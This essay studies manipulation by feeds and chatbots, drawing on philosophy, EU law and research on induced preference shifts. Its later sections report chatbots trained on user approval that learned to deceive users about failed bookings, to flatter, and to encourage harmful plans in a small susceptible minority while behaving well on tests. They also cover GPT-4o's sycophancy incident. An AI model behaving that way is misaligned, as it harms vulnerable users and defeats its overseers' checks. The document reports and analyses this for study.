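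In this section, knowledge about a person is dangerous if there is a real chance that someone will use it to get him to do things he would reject on calm reflection. This definition excludes harms that don't change what he does, such as an insurer using a record of how he spends his nights to raise his premium.

### The coach and the betting company

Knowing a person's weakness makes it easier to harm them, so it adds to the danger. But it can't be enough to make the knowledge dangerous, because the coach knows the weakness too and needs to. Nor is it necessary, since a swindler who knows only that a man hopes to retire early can sell him worthless shares.

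The company also gains when he acts against his own judgment. Suppose it keeps 8 percent of what he stakes. An offer at seven in the evening leads to a bet 5 percent of the time, for £10 on average, so it brings in an average of 0.05 × £10 × 0.08, or 4p. An offer at midnight leads to a bet 20 percent of the time, for £30 on average, and brings in 48p. Software that picks the more profitable hour will pick midnight without anyone at the company having to think about him.

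Now suppose the rules let him cancel any bet by nine the next morning, before the match begins, and he cancels nineteen out of twenty midnight bets and none of the evening ones. The midnight offer now brings in 2.4p, so the software switches to seven o'clock. The company knows as much about him as before and can reach his phone just as easily, but it earns money only from bets he still wants in the morning. (All these figures are invented.)

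Strictly speaking, such a gain is neither necessary nor sufficient. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system could behave manipulatively by chance, and that a system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to do it. But people tend to correct accidental or incompetent harm when they notice it, and they have a reason to leave harm alone when they gain from it. The coach has some of this incentive too, because if she charges by the session, she loses money when her client starts sleeping well.

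The knowledge is dangerous only if someone who has it can reach him. A company that could neither write to him nor change what he saw could only sell the fact to someone who could. Greater control increases the danger. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber's app reportedly treated drivers who tried to stop work for the day. It might tell a driver that he was $10 short of earning $330, an arbitrary target that exploited people's preoccupation with goals. It also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended. The coach has less control, because she sees her client for only an hour a week and can't change his evening as it happens.

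The viewer may not be able to see what the company knows or how it uses that knowledge. This makes it harder for him to prepare for the offer, complain about it or correct a mistake. Being hidden isn't enough to make knowledge dangerous, since the coach may keep notes that the viewer never reads. The philosophers discussed below mainly disagree about whether it is necessary, but the viewer could know exactly why the offer comes at midnight and still place the bet.

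His wants can also change. The company could exploit him without changing them, and the coach may change them for the better, so a change in wants is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger. But it can make the danger worse. If a year of offers leaves him seeing nothing wrong with betting at midnight, he will stop cancelling in the morning, and both the rule that protected him and any survey that relies on his regret will stop working.

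Obstacles to leaving, such as a cancellation form that takes an hour to find, mostly affect how long the harm lasts. A gambler could lose a month's wages on the first night, before he even thought of leaving. He might also find it just as hard to leave a good doctor.

None of these conditions alone makes the knowledge dangerous. The combination that comes closest is a holder who can reach the person the knowledge is about, gains when that person acts against their own judgment, and is not restrained by conscience, law or competition. Even then, the knowledge has to change what the person does, and how much it does so has to be tested by experiment.

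### Hidden influence

Neither the betting company's staff nor its software had to form a plan against him. A video feed can involve even less ill intent. Suppose its model always shows the clip with the highest expected watch time. Nobody at the company has heard of the midnight viewer, and its engineers would be sorry to learn that he sleeps only five hours. Whether this feed manipulates him depends on which philosopher's definition of manipulation we use.

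Susser and colleagues start with the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that long summer evenings bring more customers, or offer overtime pay, and both are forms of persuasion. She can threaten to sack anyone who refuses, which is coercion. In all these cases the staff know why they are working late. Susser and colleagues think manipulation is different because it influences people's decisions in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

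Susser and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one story, her friends keep putting fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. In another, different friends, who know she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will probably see them. She reads the articles and stays sober. They say that only the second group manipulated her, even though it led her to the better decision. She knew that the first group was tempting her, so she could take that into account when she decided.

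The quarrel clips look more like the martinis than the articles, at least if the midnight viewer knows that the app selects clips to keep him watching. Susser and colleagues also count influence as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. By both tests, the feed doesn't manipulate him. But they have a looser category, "manipulative practices", for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The feed might fall into this category if the company had studied its own late-night figures for years.

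In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook strategy document. According to the newspaper, the document described how the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Advertisers could supposedly reach children as young as fourteen at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said that the analysis was meant to show marketers how people express themselves, not to target adverts. If that is true, only Facebook's own policy stopped it from using what it knew about teenagers' feelings to target them.

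The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too vague. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet doesn't know which psychological mechanism makes the picture work, but few people would say the government is manipulating him. Susser and colleagues answer that he can reasonably assume that health officials want to put him off smoking. If he learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, he would rightly feel manipulated.

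By this test, whether a feed manipulates someone depends largely on what she assumes about it. If she believes that the app shows her what it predicts she will be glad to have seen, she is relying on a false assumption, and the feed could be manipulating her. The same feed might not manipulate someone who has read a few newspaper articles about engagement, since that person probably doesn't make the same assumption.

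The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, and gives examples in *(Online) manipulation* (2021). In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, Zaire, an expert in online advertising, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

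Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases either the person couldn't resist, and someone coerced her, or she could, and she acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits the midnight viewer very well. Nobody has threatened him or removed his other options, but saying that he acted on a bad reason leaves out the company that spent years finding out which bad reason works on him.

Klenk has another argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to be successfully hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would manipulate a slow buyer but not an alert one, even if he said the same words to both. The definition also suggests the wrong remedy, because governments could claim to fight manipulation by teaching the public to spot it while leaving the companies alone.

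AI researchers still use the hidden-influence definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her, and studies whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counter its effects. Disclosure may well help people who misunderstand what a chatbot is doing, but it is less help to a man who has known for years that the next clip is meant to keep him watching.

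### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively if he uses some method to get someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. He may plan it carefully, but he is careless about her reasons in that he would have chosen the same method even if it revealed none of them.

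*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) extends this to systems without intentions by considering the function of a means of influence. If the function of a "watch next video" prompt is to increase watching, and not to reveal reasons to watch, the prompt is manipulative whatever anyone intended. The paper also mentions website tools that test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. That design may trick customers into staying subscribed, and the owner, who only wanted better sales, may never have looked at it.

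On this account, the feed is manipulative even if nobody intends harm, but so is everything the feed shows. If the model picks a lesson on sharpening knives because the man will probably watch it to the end, it takes no more account of his reasons than when it picks a quarrel, although he may be glad of the lesson for years. Parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining also count as manipulative. Klenk accepts this, because he intends "manipulative" as a description and leaves open whether a particular case is wrong. But that means we can't use the term to decide which feeds to worry about.

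Showing people the reasons for a recommendation may not be enough. Brown imagines telling his partner to take a new job because it would halve her commute, which gives her a reason to consider. A feed could display a true explanation to a viewer, such as that it recommended a clip because men with similar records keep watching it after midnight. That would explain the recommendation without giving him a reason to watch.

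### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions of manipulation into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

The idea of bypassing reason fits autoplay, which starts the next clip before the viewer has decided anything, but taken literally it covers little else. People can still think when they are flattered or made to feel guilty, and viewers can still think about whether to stop. A looser version, which counts any influence that works by non-rational means, is too broad. It would also count dressing up for a date, which is meant to make an impression even though one good outfit is weak evidence of what someone is like on an ordinary day.

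Noggle's own early account, from 1996, treats manipulation as a form of trickery. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever is most relevant to the choice at hand. The feed shifts the viewer's attention from his seven o'clock alarm to two strangers in a car park, but trickery requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and nobody is attempting that here. Klenk observes that definitions that require intention fail to cover any manipulation that emerges from an automated system.

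Pressure includes nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, which are neither hidden nor deceptive. An app that sends a notification every evening until the user opens it applies pressure, but a feed that simply has another clip ready does not.

Some philosophers join the definitions with "or", so that either trickery or pressure is enough. This covers more familiar examples. Klenk objects that it also keeps the mistakes of each definition, and that a single remedy may not work for both. A disclaimer, for example, might weaken a trick but would do little about nagging.

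### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four ways a system's influence on people can vary and how hard each is to measure, but they don't offer a definition.

A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether one arrow leads from what the system shows to a user's habits, and another from those habits to the system's later reward. A video feed whose objective is total watch time over a year has this incentive, but one whose objective covers only the next clip does not. The diagram doesn't show whether training will lead the system to act on the incentive.

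Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a technical sense that can apply to a ranking model without any claim about minds. On one definition they report, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The feed arguably meets all four conditions for his watching another clip, so it may intend that result. The harm, an hour's lost sleep, is a side effect, because nothing in the feed's data records sleep. Carroll and colleagues stress that this doesn't relieve the feed's designers of responsibility.

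Influence can be more or less covert. A person may not know how a system makes its choices, how engineers trained it, or that it exists, and it isn't clear which of these gaps in knowledge matters most. Asking people whether an app has influenced them is unreliable because the question may prompt them to say yes.

To judge whether a feed harms someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the midnight viewer sleeps five and a half hours on nights when he uses the feed. He might sleep six and a half if the app showed clips in chronological order, seven if he had no screen, and five and a half if he watched television instead. Depending on the comparison, he loses an hour of sleep to the feed, an hour and a half, or none. The comparison is more contentious for political opinions, because someone has to say which opinions people would have formed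 naturally and whether those would have been better.

Carroll and colleagues think it goes too far to count all intentional influence as manipulation, even though doing so would avoid these judgments. For example, a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises is useful only if it changes what she believes about maths, and she may have asked it to.

### What about ordinary advertising?

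Advertisers have always tried to learn what people want and use that knowledge to sell them things. In the table, a perfume advert with a film star meets several of the tests at least as clearly as the feed does.

| Account of manipulation | The feed that nobody aims at him | The perfume advert |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if someone means to hide how it works | Yes, if the star's appeal is meant to work on readers unnoticed |
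| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason | Yes for autoplay, doubtful for the rest | Yes, if any non-rational influence counts |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the advertiser means to mislead |
| Pressure | Only if notifications nag him | No |
| Four axes | Clear incentive to hold attention, intent in a technical sense, some covertness, harm that depends on the comparison | Clear incentive and intent, little covertness, usually little harm |

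A critic of feeds could accept this and say that some advertising is manipulative too. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought so in 1958, when he compared the consumer to a man whom demons make crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Philosophers have disagreed about it since. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that its critics vastly overestimate its power. The same could be true of feeds.

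The conditions that separate the coach from the betting company also separate the advert from the feed, but only by degree. The perfume company doesn't know that a magazine reader is awake at midnight, and it can't replace the star in its advert with someone he finds more attractive when he turns the page. The magazine also ends, unlike the feed. This is why Susser and colleagues treat targeting as an aggravating condition. In their view, a hidden influence is manipulative even when it is untargeted, but it is more worrying the more closely it fits one person's vulnerabilities.

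Noggle argues that being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't justify every way of influencing them. The argument is about "nudges", small changes in how officials or shops present options that steer people without forbidding anything. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes, so that the rival is late for his interview. The same reply applies to defenders of feeds, who sometimes say that a company can't avoid influencing people because it has to put the clips in some order.

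### Knowing and caring

A system that understood the midnight viewer well still might not want to let him sleep. David Hume gave the classic reason for this doubt in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but they also need a desire to act on. A confidence trickster and a widow's daughter may both understand perfectly how lonely the widow is, but the trickster wants her money and the daughter wants to help her.

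Some philosophers reply that the trickster's understanding is incomplete, because anyone who fully grasped her loneliness as a reason to help would feel some pull to do so. Even if they are right about people, a ranking formula works differently. Suppose a company has good estimates of whether the viewer will watch a clip and whether he will regret it the next morning, and ranks clips by

score = Pr(watch) + w × Pr(regret)

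where w is a weight that the company chooses. For the quarrel, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8. For the knife lesson, they are 0.6 and 0.1.

| Weight on regret (w) | Quarrel | Lesson | Clip shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Quarrel |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Lesson |
| +0.5 | 1.30 | 0.65 | Quarrel |

The knowledge is the same in every row, and improving the estimates doesn't change w. A company might even choose a positive w if it found that people who regret a session come back sooner, as some gamblers do to win back their losses. Better estimates of regret would then help it harm them more precisely.

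Rob Bensinger made the corresponding point about much more powerful systems in "The genie knows, but doesn't care", a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong. He was answering people who thought that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers had meant. Bensinger agreed that it might understand them perfectly, but argued that it would use that understanding to pursue whatever goal they had actually built into it. Their real intentions would guide it only if they had made those intentions its goal. A feed is much less powerful, but a company can likewise have a good model of what its users regret and give it no weight.

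Knowledge still matters to anyone building a system to serve people. The company in the second row couldn't penalise regret without estimating it, and a coach who cares about her client but misunderstands his problem may give him useless advice. Accurate knowledge makes it possible to help someone or to exploit him, but doesn't determine which will happen.

### Would it be safer to know his ideals?

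If the trouble is that companies learn about people's impulses, they might do better to learn what people endorse, as Ashton and Franklin recommend. They suggest that a recommender could warn a user how a recommendation might change his preferences and ask whether he is comfortable with that, much as film classification warns people what a film contains. It could also show him the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for musicals from the 1970s, and let him correct them.

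But ideals can be exploited too. The father's guilt trip works because his daughter loves her parents. If the betting company learned that the midnight viewer wants above all to be a good father, it could replace its offers about the thrill of winning with pictures of the holiday his children have never had. A sleep app company that knew how ashamed he is of his late nights could sell him an expensive course after each late night.

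Such appeals may be harder to resist than temptation. He can at least disown an impulse the next morning, but when the company plays on his hopes for his children, the values that would normally lead him to object give him a reason to accept. Yet an ideal also gives him a standard for judging the offer. By thinking about what he hopes for his children, he may come to see that they would rather have a father who is awake at breakfast.

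A system could also act on his ideals without telling him. If he wants to sleep, it might fill his feed with dull clips after midnight. He would go to bed earlier and be glad of it, but on Susser and colleagues' account this would still be manipulation, like the articles about calories. Their companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), says that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy. A simple remedy is to let him switch on a "boring after midnight" setting himself, so that the same clips help him carry out his own decision.

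Asking for consent works less well when the system can change what people consent to. Ashton and Franklin warn that a recommender could change which preferences someone wants to have, and then legitimately satisfy the new preferences. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people both before and after a change. If a viewer wanted the change beforehand and approves of it afterwards, there is little to object to. The case is harder if he would have refused beforehand but approves afterwards. Both indoctrinated people and many adults whose parents made them learn the piano fit that description.

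A company may have good reason not to act on the answers. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Meta asking users how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month. If a user says "less", acting on that answer would cost the company revenue. They add that it may be wrong to respect some second-order preferences at all. A man's wish for help in hating his neighbours more would be an example.

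So a model of the preferences a person endorses is safer only when something ties the interests of whoever holds the model to those preferences, as the right to cancel did for the bets. Otherwise, the model gives its holder a second way to influence that person.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, sets the legal limits. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or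 a specific social or economic situation, where they distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

The word "purposefully" raises the same difficulty as the feed that intends nothing. While the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed reading it in terms of incentive, intent and covertness. Intent here distinguishes systematic manipulation from an accident and doesn't require a machine to reason like a person. The final text partly follows that reading, since an effect on behaviour can be enough and, according to the Act's preamble, nobody needs to have intended the harm. But manipulative techniques must still be purposeful, so a company may be able to argue that its software merely optimised watch time.

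The betting company would face more legal risk than the feed. If the man lost his savings and the company knew why its midnight offers worked, a regulator could at least try to make a case under (a). Acting on impulse late at night is not in itself one of the vulnerabilities listed in (b), although serious debt might count as an economic situation. Five hours' sleep on one night is not significant harm, but under the preamble harm can accumulate. The preamble also does not treat common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, as harmful manipulation in themselves. This answers the objection from advertising by exempting most of it.

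The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a lower bar in one respect, because it doesn't require significant harm. Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it doesn't cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, and it applies only to platforms that publish material from their users, which betting apps normally don't do. Other articles require platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems and the largest platforms to offer a version that isn't based on profiling. The midnight viewer could therefore choose a feed that doesn't use his record, if he did so at a calm hour and kept to it.

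The European Commission has used this law against specific designs. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account. In February 2026 it published preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes any decision.

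These cases concern features that millions of people see. Proving that a company exploited one person is much harder. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Lauren Willis's argument that courts can't easily ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advert when software aimed it at a particular individual at a particular moment. A company that generates a different experience for every customer may not even be able to recover what a particular customer saw.

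## Can a system learn to manipulate people without being told to?

Engineers train a feed's model on how people react, and what the feed shows people can change how they react later. Those two facts can be enough for a system to start changing what people want, even if nobody at the company has thought of it. The process has four steps:

1. The system shows a viewer a clip, and his reaction, such as a click, counts as its reward.
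2. Seeing the clip also changes him a little, so he becomes more or less likely to click on similar clips.
3. Training makes the system repeat whatever choices came before a high total reward.
4. If the total includes his later clicks, training also favours choices that raised it by changing him.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, caused by what a system shows or tells them. A system can produce one without any concept of persuasion if it has records in which some sequences of clips led to more clicks than others.

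### Ten clips for one viewer

Suppose a feed shows the midnight viewer ten clips in a row, and each is either calm or full of outrage. He clicks on a calm clip with probability 0.5. He clicks on outrage with probability 0.4 at first, but after he has seen one such clip the figure rises to 0.8 and stays there. (The numbers are invented.)

A system that looks one step ahead compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows a calm clip. That clip doesn't change him, so the system makes the same choice all ten times, for an expected total of 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks. A system that plans all ten steps shows outrage clips from the start, for an expected total of 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks.

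Let u_t be his tastes when clip t appears, a_t be that clip, and r(u, a) be the chance that a person with tastes u clicks on clip a.

One-step system: choose a_t to maximise r(u_t, a_t)

Planner: choose a_1 to a_10 to maximise r(u_1, a_1) + … + r(u_10, a_10)

Each u after the first depends on the earlier clips, so showing a clip can raise the planner's total even when the clip's own clicks wouldn't justify it. Here the planner loses 0.1 of a click on the first clip and gains 0.3 on every later one, so its total is already higher after two clips. Tastes usually change more slowly than this, but if the viewer had to see k outrage clips before his tastes changed, the expected total would be 0.4k + 0.8(10 − k) clicks, which is still more than 5 for any k up to seven.

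*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result for a person with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by changing the person's tastes.

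Looking only one step ahead does not fully protect the viewer. Suppose the one-step system picks a clip at random one time in ten to gather data, and half of those random clips are outrage. The chance that he has seen at least one outrage clip is 40 percent after ten clips and over 99 percent after a hundred. From then on, the system compares 0.8 with 0.5 and shows him outrage nearly every time, taking advantage of a change in him that it was not optimizing for.

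Short planning can also do harm that longer planning would avoid. Suppose a viewer being shown ten clips clicks on an ordinary video with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.7. After one piece of clickbait, he distrusts the feed, and those probabilities fall to 0.2 for ordinary videos and 0.3 for clickbait. A system that maximizes only the next click shows clickbait every time and gets 0.7 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.4 clicks on average. A system that plans across all ten clips shows clickbait only at the end and gets 9 × 0.5 + 0.7, or 5.2. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

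### When a short-sighted learner stops being short-sighted

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* whether systems built to look one step ahead ignore what comes later. They call an incentive hidden if a system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and devised very simple tests to see which training methods keep it hidden.

In one test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

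| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always brings 0.5 more reward in the current round, so a program that maximizes only its immediate reward should defect. But a program that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like showing the first outrage clip, because it lowers the reward now and raises it later.

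Ordinary learners nearly always defected, as intended. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and, at intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the copies often learned to cooperate. Each copy still learned only from its current reward, but copies that happened to cooperate scored higher at selection time, so they spread.

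A standard method called Q-learning sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating in 80 to 90 percent of rounds, although the researchers had set it to ignore the future. It tended to repeat its last move, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which made cooperation look better than it was.

Krueger and his co-authors also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased a simulated reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing readers' interests, or by driving away readers who were hard to predict. Over 20 trials, selection among copies made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster and further. Recommenders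 trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it, but only above 60 percent accuracy.

These shifts were possible because the researchers had built them into the simulation. The experiment shows that changing the training method can make them larger even when the stated goal stays the same. The researchers also tried moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

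Companies select among models too. An engineer may train every version of a ranking model to predict only the next click, but if the company keeps whichever version gets the most use in a two-week trial, its choice also depends on what users do after that click. Krueger and his co-authors didn't study real companies, so how much this matters in practice is unknown.

### Moving tastes in a simulation

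*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted recommenders with ones that planned ahead. Each simulated user's tastes were a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Over ten steps, these tastes drifted towards whatever would suit the items the user expected to see. Users whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' tastes into those regions.

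The researchers then scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions of the recommenders to maximise the sum of the three scores, which penalised changing users' tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
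|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got the most engagement by changing its users' tastes so that they liked the items they chose. Judged by their original tastes, users gained nothing from those items. The one-step recommender also changed users' tastes, but to a lesser degree.

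With the penalty, the planner chose items that suited users' original tastes much better. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss that the paper describes as slight but a company probably would not. The penalised planner also had the highest total of the three scores, but the researchers had trained it to maximise that total, so the result shows only that the training worked.

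A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also estimated them from records of what users had seen and chosen. The estimates correctly ranked the penalised planners above the unpenalised ones, but they overrated the unpenalised ones. One unpenalised planner had a true total of 3.36 and an estimated total of 7.17. Such estimates might help a company choose between two very different designs, but it couldn't rely on them to show that either was safe.

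The researchers chose a setting in which a planner would gain by changing people's tastes. Their results show that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does on real platforms.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can also influence the person who rates it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Each round of training made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the next round started from the updated model.

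They tried this in four settings, where the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in different ways:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings:** the booking system failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
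- **Advice:** users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics:** users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

Only the advice setting closely resembles the ten clips, because there the chatbot gained by first changing what the user did. In the therapy and politics settings, it learned which reply each user would approve of. So a system can learn to exploit what someone already wants without looking ahead.

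The researchers doubted that all therapy users would reward encouragement to harm themselves, so they split the users into a majority who rewarded good advice and a minority who rewarded bad advice. The minority's descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly. The result also held when these users were not described as gullible.

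This makes the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying but steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

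When the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. We can't conclude from this that it had a plan, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its replies.

No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Training over up to ten steps did not significantly increase harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. They found similar behaviour in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan worked on both this study and the one with simulated tastes, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

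### Sycophancy in use

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, changed the chatbot's instructions two days later to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

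For the update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and the company went by the trial results. Its pre-release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy.

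*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, repeats the company's first explanation for the model's sycophancy, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is the closest real case to the simulated chatbots, because OpenAI rewarded approval and the chatbot became sycophantic. But OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once, and its conclusion about the ratings is tentative.

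Controlled experiments give better evidence of what sycophancy does to people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases. Because the sample included only unfavourable verdicts, the figure doesn't show how often models and people disagree about disputes in general.

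They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person asking for advice. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's average ratings were, on seven-point scales.

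| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic version's answers about 9 percent higher for quality in both experiments, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Personality and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects. This suggests sycophancy works on more than a gullible minority like the one in Williams's simulation.

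Willingness to apologise is a want, and one conversation changed it, at least while people answered the questions. But the experiments compared two chatbots with each other, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic version making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, was led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations by three risks: that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, lead them to value judgments that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, for instance, users asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's messages word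 for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At a service with ten million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would still mean 10,000 conversations a day.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings alone would therefore reward some of the riskiest conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

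Most of the study's findings concern the potential for harm, because researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. But some users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with comments like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given before such a message is sent can't reflect later regret. The study was observational, and the people who rated conversations may differ from those who didn't. The study also suggests that people may simply like to defer to someone else.

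### Which changes are wrong?

Teachers and therapists also change what people want, often deliberately. A pupil who hated poetry may leave school loving it. Krueger and colleagues stress that a system's effects on people aren't bad in themselves, and give the example of a collision warning that changes how drivers behave. The mathematics of the ten clips would be the same if we replaced "outrage" with "poetry", so we can't use it to judge whether the change was welcome.

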